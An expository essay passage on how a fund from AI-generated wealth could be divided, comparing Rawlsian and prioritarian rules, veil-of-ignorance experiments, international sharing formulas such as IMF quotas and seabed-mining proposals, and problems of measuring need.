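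Harsanyi is right that the number of people is irrelevant, but Rawls also draws another distinction. The difference principle governs the rules under which people produce and earn things together. When people divide a given stock of goods that they did not produce, Rawls thinks it natural to go by need, or even to maximise satisfaction, unless the recipients prefer equality. A fund for AI wealth has features of both cases. Most recipients will not have built the AI systems, but the rules of the fund affect how much companies produce. A law such as S. 4825 would clearly be part of a country's economic institutions. Anthropic's voluntary fund is harder to place because, as *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* notes, scholars disagree about whether private companies belong to the "basic structure" that Rawls's principles govern.

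Rawls also avoids the objection through his choice of measure. He compares people by what he calls primary goods, things anybody can use whatever their aims: rights, liberties, opportunities, powers, income and wealth. He does not compare how much satisfaction people get from them. If money is the only good to share, each of the 1,001 people gets 100, and no one person can use up the fund. By the same reasoning, the two people in the earlier example get 50 each.

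This measure leaves the disabled person worse off, which is why Sen and others criticise it. Sen would look instead at what people are able to do with their goods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls agreed that it would be unfair to use the same index for people with serious disabilities. He left their care to principles of health care and special assistance, which he did not fully work out. For the difference principle, the least advantaged are people who do their share of work, such as unskilled workers on the lowest incomes. A fund whose recipients have no work to do can't adopt that definition unchanged.

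Weighted priority limits the problem without ignoring disability. In the example, the ill person gets 100 if *ε* is 1, 9,100 if it is 2, and 91,000 if it is 5. With an *ε* of 2, each of the others gives up only 9 of their 100, which many people would accept. With an *ε* of 5, the result is almost as extreme as maximin. Before adopting a set of weights, a designer should therefore test it on cases involving the people who are hardest to help.

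### What people choose behind a veil

In *Choosing Justice*, the political scientists Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) tested which rule for distributing income people would agree on if they did not know their own position. Groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland considered four rules: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average above a floor, or maximise the average while limiting the gap between top and bottom.

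In the basic version, the students first passed a test on the rules and practised using them individually. After each practice choice, they drew a slip from a bag, which assigned them to one of five income classes and paid $1 for every $10,000 of that class's income. Then each group discussed the rules, for about 25 minutes on average, and voted by secret ballot. If the group agreed unanimously on a rule, the experimenters used it to select the incomes from which the students drew their pay. Otherwise, they selected the incomes at random.

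One practice problem suggests why a floor might appeal to them. If the five classes are equally large, maximising the average gives an average income of $21,600 and a lowest income of $12,000. A floor of $14,000 lowers the average by only $400, to $21,200. Maximising the lowest income raises it to $15,000 but lowers the average to $18,200.

Of the 81 groups that chose a rule, one chose to maximise the lowest income and ten chose to maximise the average. About three quarters chose a floor on income. One participant wanted to be rich, but without the feeling that other people were hungry. Frohlich and Oppenheimer cite the philosopher R. M. Hare, who compared a floor to fire insurance. People insure their houses to rule out a disaster, which is different from making the worst outcome as good as possible no matter what else they give up.

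The groups agreed much less about the size of the floor. The average floor was between about $10,300 and $11,300 at the three North American universities, slightly above a hypothetical poverty line of $10,000, but $19,700 in Warsaw. Rawls saw this kind of disagreement as a weakness of floors, because people with different views of basic needs will keep arguing about the level. Maximin avoids that argument by making the minimum as high as possible, though a government still has to find out which policy achieves this.

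People also favoured an income floor in later experiments. In one with 470 participants at two American sites, 11% gave first place to maximising the lowest income, while a floor had an average rank of 1.6 out of 4. In a 2013 experiment with a miniature democracy, participants generally accepted stark inequality if there was a strong income floor.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, applied the idea to an AI assistant. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, on a field that could be rich or poor, and chose whom the assistant would help. The assistant could either help those with the poorest fields or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the richest. Only some participants knew how rich their own field was when they chose.

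In four of the studies, the participants who did not know were more likely to help the worst off, with odds between 2.2 and 9.3 times as high. The odds in the second study were 2.6 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 72%. The fifth study replaced the descriptions of the two rules with "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the effect was no longer statistically significant.

The researchers then assigned people to new fields and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some of those who had chosen to help the worst off now stood to gain by switching. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. In the first study, mentions of fairness in people's explanations accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5%. This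 counts against treating the veil purely as a gamble, as both the maximin rule and Harsanyi's equal chances do.

Weidinger and colleagues did not offer participants a floor, so their result is compatible with the earlier one. People may prefer helping the worst off to maximising the total and still prefer a floor to both. None of these experiments can show which rule is right, and choices about a few dollars or trees are weak evidence of how people would choose when a lifetime's income is at stake. But a designer who needs broad agreement has good reason to start with a floor.

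### When the fund is vast

A floor that is expensive today could become very cheap. Guaranteeing everybody €15,000 a year takes 30% of all income if the average income is €50,000. If the average rose a hundredfold, it would take 0.3%. But this saving disappears if the floor rises with other incomes. A floor of one third of the median income, one possibility Rawls discussed, would take the same share of income in a rich economy as in a poor one.

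Carl Shulman, co-author of the papers on digital minds, estimated in a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin that capturing 5% or 10% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would provide about a million watts per person, compared with a few thousand today. A human brain uses about 20 watts and a body about 100. If machines became as efficient as biology, a million watts could run 50,000 AI equivalents of a human brain, or 10,000 human-sized robots, for every person alive. Guaranteeing everyone 2,500 watts, roughly the average use today, would take 0.25% of that energy. These figures are averages and describe what may be physically possible, so they do not show that any particular person would get a share.

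The rules do not necessarily converge as the fund grows. If the two people in the first example shared 10,000 instead of 100, the greatest total would still give the disabled person a third of it and maximin two thirds. The disabled person would be far better off under either rule, but still only half as well off as the other person under the greatest total. The rules converge only if money eventually stops helping. If neither person gained anything from money above 5,000, every rule would give each of them 5,000. But if medicine could always help somebody slightly more, maximin would spend a vast fund on them just as it would a small one.

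Some things stay scarce however rich people become. If everybody's income rises a hundredfold, the price of a house on a popular lake will probably rise at least as much, and the same people will be able to afford it. Shulman expects land and other natural resources to become more valuable relative to many of the machines and buildings that people own today. Status is also scarce, since only one person in ten can be in the top tenth. So is political power, because the more influence one group has over a decision, the less others have. Hibbard warns in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that unequal wealth may also turn into unequal intelligence. A person with 50,000 AI workers would have enormous abilities by today's standards and might still lose every negotiation with somebody who had 50 million.

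Maximin lets owners keep half of their profits in the earlier example because taking more would shrink the fund. This usual defence of inequality doesn't work for land or political power, because a tax on the value of bare land does not reduce the amount of land, and giving everyone an equal vote does not reduce the number of decisions to make. Maximin therefore supports sharing land rents and political power much more equally than profits. A fund that guaranteed everybody a very high income could still charge rent for land, as Paine proposed, and prevent its richest contributors from controlling how it votes its stock.

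## Dividing a fund among nations

An international fund may have to pay governments instead of people. Suppose such a fund has $1 trillion to divide among three nations. North has 100 million people with an average income of $60,000 a year, Middle has 300 million with $20,000, and South has 600 million with $5,000. These incomes are not adjusted for the lower prices in poor countries. The table shows how much each nation would get per person under six rules.

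| Rule | North | Middle | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares per state | $3,333 | $1,111 | $556 |
| By size of economy | $4,000 | $1,333 | $333 |
| Equal shares per person | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| By the square root of population divided by income | $801 | $801 | $1,133 |
| By population divided by income | $122 | $366 | $1,463 |
| Maximin on average income | $0 | $0 | $1,667 |

Equal shares per state give each person in North six times as much as each person in South, because North has fewer people. They also reward nations for splitting up. If South became six states of 100 million people each, it would have six of the eight shares and get $1,250 per head.

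Division by size of economy raises every nation's income by the same 6.7%, so the average income in North stays twelve times that in South. Even maximin, which would raise South's average income to $6,667, only lowers the ratio to nine. It would take $9,000 billion to bring South's average income level with Middle's, and maximin gives Middle nothing from any smaller fund. Maximising total wellbeing would also give Middle nothing from such a fund if wellbeing were calculated only from average incomes, on the assumption that an extra dollar helps poorer people more.

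A single formula covers four of the six rules. If *P* is a nation's population and *y* its income per head, its share of the fund is

*P·y^(−η) ÷ the sum of P·y^(−η) over all nations*

Setting *η* to −1 divides the fund in proportion to the size of each economy, 0 gives every person an equal share, and 1 divides it in proportion to population divided by income per person. As *η* rises further, the rule approaches maximin. When *η* is 2, North gets $11 per person, Middle $101 and South $1,614. Middle loses most of its payment, although its income per person is only a third of North's.

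### Special drawing rights: division by quota

In August 2021 the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, created about $650 billion of special drawing rights, which governments can exchange for major currencies. The IMF divided them among its members in proportion to their quotas, which also determine how much each member pays in and most of its votes. Quotas depend largely on the size of a country's economy, though trade and political bargains affect them too. The United States received about $113 billion, or $340 per person, and Nigeria received about $3.4 billion, or $16 per person.

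This rule makes some sense for the IMF's purpose, because a country that trades more may need larger reserves, but it is much harder to defend as a way of sharing wealth. The payment was also only partly a gift, because a government that exchanges its rights has to pay interest on them. Rich countries later pledged to pass on about $100 billion worth of their rights to countries in greater need, mostly as loans.

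IMF members had already agreed on quotas, so the IMF could distribute $650 billion within months of deciding to, whereas the next two precedents have distributed nothing.

### The seabed formulas: population divided by income

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, minerals on the deep seabed outside national waters are the common heritage of mankind. The convention's members must share the benefits of mining them equitably, with particular regard to developing countries. *Equitable Sharing of Financial and other Economic Benefits from Deep-Seabed Mining*, a 2021 technical study by the International Seabed Authority, compares three formulas for dividing the money among 167 states.

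The original formula gives each state a share in proportion to its population divided by its average income. Ghana, for example, has 0.44% of the population of these states and about a tenth of their average income, and would get about 0.66% of the money. This is only 1.5 times its share of the population, because many people in other countries are also poor.

The study offers two alternatives because its original formula spreads the money so unevenly among states. India would get 30.8%, while the smallest recipient would get less than $4 out of $100 million. One alternative sets a minimum share of 0.001% and a maximum of 16.31%. The other, the geometric mean, takes the square root of population divided by income, which reduces the largest share to 7.8%. India has about a fifth of the people, so both alternatives would give the average Indian less than an equal share per person, even though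 India is much poorer than average.

The three-nation example has the same problem. If no nation could get more than half of the fund, and the original formula divided the rest, South would get $833 per head and Middle $1,500. Under the geometric mean, the payment per head depends only on the size of a nation's economy. North and Middle both have economies of $6,000 billion, so their people get $801 each, although people in North have three times the income of people in Middle.

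The International Seabed Authority nevertheless finds that the geometric mean is the most equitable of the three formulas and the best for global welfare, based on how evenly each spreads the money among states. A perfect division by that standard would give Nauru, with about 12,000 people, as much as India. A designer who cares about people should prefer the original formula, perhaps with a small floor to cover each government's costs of taking part.

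The value of 1 for *η* comes from what countries pay towards the UN budget. The study treats these payments as an income tax and assumes they are meant to demand an equal sacrifice from each country. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, giving up 0.1% of income is the same sacrifice for every country, so payments in proportion to income imply an *η* of 1. The method is clever because it finds a value that governments have in effect already accepted, but what they pay for the UN's running costs may be a poor guide to how they would share a windfall.

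No formula is in force. The Authority's council delayed the mining rules at its July 2026 meeting, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026) reports that the annual session ended without agreement on them. The Authority is also considering a Common Heritage Fund, which would spend the money on research and training instead of paying it to governments.

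The formula for dividing a fund may matter less than the amount of money in it. *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area* (Bombaka and Tippet, 2026) estimates the payments from six mines under a formula proposed in 2025. The average African country would get $344,000 a year at first and about $3.4 million a year from 2036, which is roughly 12 cents per person. Mining companies would receive 98% of the revenue at first and 94% later, though they would have to pay their costs from it. Administrative costs, the International Seabed Authority's own mining business and aid to countries harmed by mining would all be funded before any general payment, and no country would be guaranteed a minimum. Greenpeace, which opposes deep-sea mining, commissioned the study, but exact figures aren't needed for its main point that a careful formula cannot do much for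 poor countries if the fund receives only a few percent of the revenue.

### Carbon budgets: equal shares per person

Several climate proposals start from the idea that everyone has an equal claim on the atmosphere. In 2009 the German Advisory Council on Global Change calculated that the world could emit 750 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels between 2010 and 2050 and still have a two-in-three chance of keeping warming below 2°C. It proposed dividing this budget among countries by population, at about 110 tonnes per person. At the emission rates of the time, the United States would have used up its share in about six years and India in almost 90. Countries that ran out could have bought unused allowances from others, so the scheme would have moved a lot of money to poorer countries.

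The Council used each country's population in 2010, so that no country could gain a larger budget through population growth. An AI fund could also fix its population figures, but a country whose population later doubled would get half as much per person. The Council also considered counting emissions since 1990, which would have left rich countries with even less. A similar question for an AI fund is whether to deduct what a nation has already gained from AI.

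Governments never adopted equal budgets. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target. Equal shares per person are the easiest of these rules to justify, but the countries whose consent was most important would have had to make the largest sacrifices.

### Do nations have claims on each other?

These precedents apply only if there is something for nations to share. Philosophers disagree about whether a rich nation owes a poor one anything beyond emergency aid, and if so, why.

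In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), Charles Beitz extends Rawls's veil of ignorance to the world, arguing that people who did not know which country they lived in would want to share natural resources, because nobody deserves to be born above an oil field. Beitz thinks this argument is stronger for resources than for talents, since talents are at least part of who somebody is. He also argues that trade and investment have connected countries so closely that the difference principle should apply globally. This second argument fits AI better, because natural resources account for only a small part of an AI company's value, while its chips, data and customers come from many countries. In the example, the difference principle would favour spending almost the whole fund on the poorest people, most of whom probably live in South.

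Thomas Pogge's Global Resources Dividend, which he defends in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), is less demanding. Governments would keep control of their natural resources but pay a small part of the value of any they used or sold. Pogge suggests raising about 1% of the world's income to reduce severe poverty. In the example, that would be $150 billion a year, or $250 for each person in South. He argues that rich countries owe this money because they uphold rules that harm the poor, such as the rule that lets anyone who seizes power in a country sell its oil and borrow in its name. On this view, payment is closer to stopping a harm than to giving aid. Critics reply that poverty has mostly domestic causes, and that it is hard to show what would have happened under different rules.

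Rawls himself rejected a global difference principle. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he argues that a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and institutions. He imagines two countries that start equally rich. One industrialises and saves, while the other prefers a more leisurely life, and decades later the first is twice as rich. Rawls sees no reason to tax the first country for the benefit of the second. He thinks richer societies have a duty to help societies that lack the means to run decent institutions, but the duty ends once those societies can run them. If South needed an average income of $5,500 for this, it would be owed $300 billion, and the duty would not cover the other $700 billion.

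David Miller reaches a similar conclusion in *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007). He holds that nations are responsible for much of what they make of their situation, because their members share aims and benefit from common institutions. In his view, everyone is owed a basic minimum, but not equality. He also doubts that anyone could measure equality between nations that value different things, such as one that prizes farmland and another that prizes wilderness.

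Holding nations responsible for their choices is difficult because nations do not choose as individuals do. A child born in South had no part in its government's decisions, nor did a dissident who opposed them. Colonial rule may also have left a country with institutions that its people did not choose. Miller accepts that responsibility is weaker where people had little control, so his view would excuse some poor nations more than others.

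The appeal to national choice is less persuasive in the case of AI. Few countries lack a leading AI industry because they chose leisure instead, and export controls would have kept some from buying the necessary chips. But Rawls and Miller have a good argument about differences that arise after the fund is divided. If two nations each received $1,000 per head and one invested it while the other spent it, the spender would have a weak claim on the investor's returns.

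### Sharing resources, access or money

A fund for nations could distribute benefits other than cash. In their 2025 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning, Clare and colleagues also consider sharing access to finished AI systems and the resources for developing them, such as computing power, data and skilled people.

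The three forms serve different aims. A country that wants to develop its own AI needs computing power and engineers, while cheap access to a foreign company's system may leave it more dependent. A country that mainly wants to reduce poverty will often prefer money, which it can spend on AI services or anything else. A government that wants influence abroad may prefer to offer access, which it can later withdraw. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful countries could use benefit sharing to pressure weaker ones.

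Access is also hard to divide equally. In January 2025, a subscription to OpenAI's ChatGPT cost $20 a month ($240 a year) everywhere. That would be 0.4% of the average income in North and 4.8% in South. If OpenAI charged everyone 0.4% of their nation's average income, the yearly price would be $240 in North, $80 in Middle and $20 in South. But people in North could pretend to be in South to get the lower price. Even free access would not help people in South who lack electricity or an internet connection.

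Sharing computing power is riskier than sharing money because recipients could use it to develop dangerous systems, though they could also spend money on chips. Dennis and colleagues suggest starting with low-risk measures such as digital infrastructure and AI applications for health, education and farming.

They also consider whether sharing is unnecessary because AI will spread through the market anyway. Prices have fallen quickly, and people in more than 150 countries have downloaded free models. This is a good reason not to spend much of a fund on access that will soon be cheap. But low prices do not give anyone in South a share of the profits, and may not help a worker whose exports AI has replaced.

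The simplest way for governments to share money would be to tax AI profits and increase foreign aid, but only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. If North met that target and gave all the money to South, each person in South would get $70 a year. As an alternative, Dennis and colleagues describe a multilateral fund that owns shares in AI companies and distributes the dividends internationally. Like universal basic capital, the fund would not depend on a yearly vote.

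### Does money paid to states reach people?

All the rules in the table except equal shares per state and equal shares per person depend on average incomes, which don't show how many people in a richer nation are poor. Suppose that 100 million people in Middle have incomes of $5,000, the same as the average in South, and the other 200 million have incomes of $27,500. Under the rule that uses population divided by income, Middle receives $366 for each of its poor people, while South receives $1,463 for each person with the same income and for each rich landowner. The fund could avoid this by applying the formula to regions or households, but it would then need much better data.

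How much people receive depends on how much their governments pass on. If South's government passed on half of its payment, each person would get about $730, less than they would get from equal shares paid directly. The rule that favours South is better for its people only if at least 68% of the money reaches them. If direct payments lost 10% to administration, that threshold would be 62%.

Evidence from foreign aid suggests that corruption takes some of the money but far from all of it. *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid*, by the economists Jørgen Juel Andersen, Niels Johannesen and Bob Rijkers, found that when the World Bank paid out money to highly aid-dependent countries, deposits in offshore banks rose by about 7.5% of the aid. This figure leaves out money that officials spent at home or lost through bad projects, so the total loss was probably larger. A much bigger fund might also attract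 more theft.

Direct payments bypass the treasury, but a government could still respond by raising taxes or cutting services. Some things that only a government can provide, such as a power grid or a vaccination programme, may also benefit people more than an extra $1,000. Dennis and colleagues leave the choice open. They note that paying people directly lets outsiders decide how to allocate resources inside a country, a more serious objection as the sums grow, while paying through governments invites political interference.

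Pogge proposed that the fund pay governments that used the money well and work through UN agencies or charities elsewhere, which would also give governments a reason to improve. This seems sensible, provided that the rules are public and those judging the governments are independent of the countries that pay. Otherwise, the paying countries could label any government they disliked as corrupt. A safer version might guarantee part of each nation's share to its people directly, so that a dispute with their government never deprived them of the whole share.

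### Why the leading states have to agree

No world government can make North pay. The fund therefore has to leave North at least as well off as it would be on its own, a requirement economists call a participation constraint. Suppose AI will earn the $1,000 billion if all three nations cooperate, and North could earn $500 billion alone. Equal shares per person would give North $100 billion, so it will refuse. If North receives the minimum of $500 billion, or $5,000 per head, and the seabed formula divides the rest, Middle gets $185 per head and South gets $741.

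North may demand more than the minimum. If the three nations bargain over the $500 billion that cooperation adds and each take a third, North gets $6,667 per head, Middle $556 and South $278. South does worse under this split than under any rule in the table, though all three nations still gain from signing.

How much a nation can demand depends on which other nations need it. Suppose Middle makes the machines that chip factories depend on, so that North could earn only $200 billion alone but $900 billion with Middle. South then adds $100 billion, or $167 per person. If South asks for more than that, North and Middle will do better without it. A rule that gives South $1,463 per person can therefore be fair and still have no chance of adoption. A division that every nation accepts may also be unfair, because some nations may have had little power to refuse it.

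A powerful country may prefer to stay out of a sharing arrangement, as the United States has with deep-sea mining. It never ratified the Convention on the Law of the Sea. It has begun a process to license mining in international waters itself, according to *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group that opposes the mining. Any revenue from those licences would be outside the sharing formula.

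### The strategic case for sharing

Leading states might share benefits with other countries in return for commitments they cannot easily buy at home, such as common safety standards, protection of AI models from theft, or a promise not to race to build dangerous systems. If North values such commitments at $200 billion, it will accept $300 billion in cash instead of $500 billion. The seabed formula could then give Middle $259 per head and South $1,037 per head, with South's amount slightly more than an equal share per person.

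This argument can persuade governments that have no interest in global justice, but it directs the money towards countries that could cause trouble. A poor country with no chips, no AI industry and no important market has little to offer. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) predicts that competition between the United States and China will shape who gets what, much as it shapes foreign aid, and will reinforce the power of both. The paper suggests looking for countries that could bargain on behalf of others. India, for example, is a huge market for AI companies and might demand access to advanced systems as well as the means to build its own.

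In the example, Middle and South could negotiate together and refuse to buy North's AI services without a deal. If this reduced North's potential earnings alone from $500 billion to $300 billion, it would free another $200 billion for them to share. The threat works only if both nations keep to it, and North would have a strong incentive to offer Middle a separate deal.

### A joint project with votes by investment

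Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) designs an agreement around these constraints. Its model is Intelsat, an organisation that the United States and other countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, in which members' votes were proportional to their investment. The United States would hold 52% of the equity in the new project. Eight other founding members, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would hold 15% between them. Other countries and companies could buy another 23%, though only countries could vote.

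The remaining 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that agree not to train the most advanced models themselves. The project would thus give a share to countries that invest nothing, unlike Bostrom's open investment model. It would divide half of this reserve equally among countries and half by population. If the project paid out the $1,000 billion in the example, the reserve would provide $217 per person in North, $106 in Middle and $78 in South.

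The half of the reserve that is split equally among countries matters most for tiny ones. With 195 countries in good standing and a world population of 8.2 billion, Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people would get about $25,600 each, and people in India about $6 each. Dividing the whole reserve by population would give everyone $12. The equal split is a poor way to help people, but it may be worth keeping if the aim is to persuade many governments to sign.

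With 52% of the votes, the United States could take ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI, would need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founding members. Forethought concedes that the choice of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but argues that it may be the only feasible way to give other countries some control. The proposal makes clear that its specific numbers are guesses. Still, it is unusually explicit that securing participation would mean giving 10% to everyone in good standing and a majority of the votes to the country that could most easily walk away.

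That country might also walk away later. Suppose North thinks it has a 40% chance of developing advanced AI first and earning the whole $1,000 billion alone, and otherwise expects nothing. Before the outcome is known, it should accept any certain share above $400 billion, or less if it dislikes risk. Once it has won, it has no financial reason to share. Forethought therefore wants half of the project's data centres outside the United States, switches that let each founding member shut them down, and encrypted models that nobody can unlock without the consent of two thirds of the founders. Poorer countries outside the founding group would have no such switch, so they would be safer receiving shares or money before anyone had won.

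## Measuring what people and nations start with

A rule that gives more to whoever has less needs some measure of what each person or nation has, and the choice of measure can decide who gets paid. Suppose a fund has €12,000 a year for whichever of these four people is worst off.

| | Income | Wealth | Could earn in a 40-hour week | Income after disability costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa, retired bookkeeper | €15,000 | €600,000 | €30,000 | €15,000 |
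| Tom, medical student | €18,000 | −€40,000 | €70,000 once qualified | €18,000 |
| Piotr, warehouse worker | €32,000 | €10,000 | €22,000 | €32,000 |
| Ines, software tester who uses a wheelchair | €35,000 | €20,000 | €35,000 | €10,000 |

Rosa is worst off by income, Tom by wealth and Piotr by what he could earn in a normal week. Ines is worst off once the fund allows for the cost of her disability.

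### Five candidate measures

Income data are the easiest to find. Rich countries have tax records and most others have household surveys. In poor countries, where few people have payslips, the surveys often measure spending instead. Crespo Cuaresma, Kharas and Suman (2026), in *The present and future of global inequality*, prefer spending for this reason, though their database of 194 countries and economies relies on models where there is no survey.

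Most of these data describe households, not the people in them. A family of four with €40,000 has €10,000 each if researchers divide by the number of people, or €20,000 each if they divide by the square root of that number, a common way to allow for shared costs such as rent. Neither figure shows whether one parent controls the money, and Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2017) warn that household data may be a poor guide to how individuals live. Income figures also leave out Rosa's house and the 58 hours a week that Piotr works.

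Data on wealth are much worse. Few countries tax wealth, so few keep a full register of it, and surveys tend to miss the richest households. Wealth also leaves out future earnings, so a fund that relied on it would pay Tom, who will soon earn more than any of the others.

Earning capacity is what somebody could earn in a standard working week, so it doesn't depend on how many hours they choose to work. Using it would direct the money to Piotr, whose income looks adequate only because of his long hours. But nobody records earning capacity, so administrators would have to estimate it from schooling, age and occupation, even though people who are alike in all three can earn very different amounts.

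Rawls's primary goods include rights and opportunities as well as money. Citizens of one country mostly have the same legal rights, so a national fund would in practice compare income and wealth. If it counted 4% of wealth as yearly income, Rosa would have €39,000 and Tom €16,400, and Tom would get the money. Rawls later suggested that leisure might count too, which would help Piotr.

Amartya Sen would compare people's capabilities, meaning what they can do or be with what they have, such as eating well, moving about or taking part in local life. A person who is fasting may eat as little as one who is starving, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. Ines has the highest income of the four, but she spends €25,000 of it on equipment, transport and help before she can do what the others do for free. Many countries survey health, schooling and housing, but these surveys mostly record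 what people do, not what they could do. For example, a man who never leaves his village may be unable to travel or may prefer to stay.

For nations, a measure of capabilities would put more weight on things such as schooling. The World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* (2025) puts average education spending per child at about €200 in Sub-Saharan Africa and €7,400 in Europe, adjusted for price differences. That 37-to-1 gap is considerably wider than the gap in average income, so a fund that measured endowments by schooling rather than income would send more of its money to Africa.

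### The index problem

To rank people by several goods at once, a fund has to decide how much of one good makes up for a lack of another. Economists call this the index problem. It doesn't arise if one person has less of everything, but that is rare. None of the four people in the table has less than another in every column.

Any formula that combines several goods contains weights, even if its users never think about them. The United Nations' Human Development Index gives each country a score between 0 and 1 for health, schooling and income, and combines them as

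*(health × schooling × income)^(1/3)*

The health score rises linearly with life expectancy, and the income score rises linearly with the logarithm of average income. Suppose that life expectancy is 80 years in North and 65 in South, the two nations from the previous section, and that average incomes, adjusted for local prices, are $60,000 and $15,000. One more year of life then raises North's score as much as an extra $6,700 of average income would, but South's only as much as an extra $1,800 or so. A designer who adopted the index would be accepting these different values for a year of life, probably without noticing.

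A public vote would be a more open way to choose weights, but most voters can walk and may give mobility too little weight. The economist Marc Fleurbaey instead favours using each person's own preferences. If Ines would give up €15,000 of her €35,000 to be able to walk, the fund would treat her as having €20,000. Another wheelchair user with the same income who has adapted and would give up only €2,000 would count as having €33,000 and get less help. This method respects what people want, but Sen has long warned that people deprived for years come to want little.

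Sen suggests ranking people only where all reasonable weights agree. This rule can't rank Rosa against Ines, but it places Kamal, with his €8 million business, above all four. A fund may therefore do better to use its measures to exclude people who are clearly rich than to search for the worst-off person.

### Prices and exchange rates

Comparing nations by income alone still requires a common currency. Market exchange rates make poor countries look poorer than they are, because rent, haircuts and many other things cost less there. Purchasing power parity (PPP) corrects for this by measuring what the income would buy at international prices. *The three eras of global inequality, 1820–2020* (Milanovic, 2024) compares the median income in the rich countries of Europe, North America and Oceania with that in the poorer parts of the world, excluding China. The ratio is about 22 to 1 at market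 rates and 8 to 1 at PPP.

In the three-nation example, average incomes at market rates were $60,000, $20,000 and $5,000. Suppose that they are $60,000, $30,000 and $15,000 at PPP. The rule that divides $1 trillion by population over income then gives these results:

| | North | Middle | South | South's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market exchange rates | $122 per person | $366 | $1,463 | 87.8% |
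| PPP | $323 per person | $645 | $1,290 | 77.4% |

South loses $104 billion, although nothing about its people has changed. PPP figures also depend on price surveys, which statisticians revise. Milanovic notes in *Global Inequality of Opportunity* (2015) that one new round of surveys sharply lowered the estimated incomes of China and India. If a revision cut South's PPP income by 40%, to $9,000, its share would return to 85%.

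Whether a fund should measure incomes at PPP or at market exchange rates depends on why it favours poor nations. Suppose the reason is that a 1% rise in income does as much good for a poor person as for a rich one. A payment of $50 is 1% of South's average income at market rates. At PPP, that income is three times as large, but the $50 also buys three times as much, so the payment is still 1% of income. A fund that pays in dollars and favours poor nations for this reason should therefore use market rates. PPP is the right measure for setting a minimum standard of living or deciding which nations are poor.

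Market rates also matter more for anything with a world price. People in South pay less for a haircut than people in North, but not for an AI chip.

### Why ability stays hidden

Within a country, people's earning ability is the hardest thing to measure. James Mirrlees made this the central problem of his 1971 theory of income tax. A government can see what people earn but not what they could earn, and able people can work less to look less able.

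Suppose a programmer can earn €30 an hour and a clerk €15. Both work 2,000 hours a year, so they earn €60,000 and €30,000. A fund meant to help people with low ability pays a grant to anyone who earns €30,000 or less. The programmer could qualify by halving her hours. She would lose €30,000 in pay but gain 1,000 free hours. If she values each free hour at €20, they are worth €20,000 to her, so any grant above €10,000 would persuade her to cut her hours. If her taxes also paid for the clerk's grant, any grant above €5,000 would be enough, because by working less she would both avoid the tax and collect the grant.

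So the clerk gets less than the fund might think fair, only because the fund can't tell the two apart. Mirrlees considered other signs of ability, such as IQ, degrees or a person's address, but thought income was probably the most reliable. A test would also fail if people got money for low scores, because anyone can answer wrongly on purpose.

In 1978 George Akerlof suggested a partial remedy that he called tagging. The government pays more to groups that contain many people in need and that others can't easily join. Age and serious disability are common tags. Because the extra money goes only to the group, the government can afford larger payments without giving everybody else a reason to work less.

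Tags help only to the extent that they are accurate. Suppose that 20 people in a town of 100 are unable to work, and that a fund has €1 million a year, enough to give everyone €10,000 in equal shares. Doctors certify 15 of the 20 as disabled and mistakenly certify 5 people who can work. If the fund pays €30,000 to each certified person and €5,000 to everyone else, the 15 who need help and are certified are much better off. The 5 whom the doctors missed get half of what equal shares would give them, and may be the worst-off people in town. A smaller supplement would harm them less but would also help the 15 less.

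### Estimating poverty from household traits

Governments that lack income records often use a proxy means test, which combines tags into one score for each household. Brown and colleagues explain that the score is based on a few traits officials can easily observe, such as the household's size and whether its head is a man or a woman. Statisticians set the weight of each trait by using a detailed survey of some households to find which traits go with low spending.

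In *A Poor Means Test?* (2018), the same economists checked the method against survey data from nine African countries. A typical version used traits such as the type of toilet, the roofing material and the education of the head of the household. On average, 48% of the people it placed in the poorest fifth did not belong there, and it missed 81% of the people who did (100% in Mali).

The main reason is that such predictions tend towards the average. The traits explained only about half of the variation in spending, and the formula overestimated the poorest fifth's spending by 50% to 100%. It did better for the poorest 40%, though 31% of the people it selected were not poor and it missed 36% of the poor. Nearly doubling the number of traits reduced the errors only modestly. A different statistical method found many more of the poor, but it also selected more people who weren't poor.

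*A Poor Means Test?* also simulates how payments based on the test would affect poverty. The budget would have been just enough to lift everyone in the poorest fifth over the poverty line if each of them had received exactly the amount they needed. With the test, the poverty rate fell from 20% to about 16%. Giving everyone the same amount did almost as well on average, and did better in three of the nine countries. When the formula was one or two years out of date, the proportion of wrongly selected people rose from 48% to 55%.

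Some of these errors come from the surveys, since people misremember what they spend. *A very poor means test?* finds that such mistakes increase targeting errors by 10% to 34% when a programme uses a fixed poverty line of $1.25 a day, but make little difference when it selects, say, the poorest 30%. A fund that uses such a test should therefore select people by rank.

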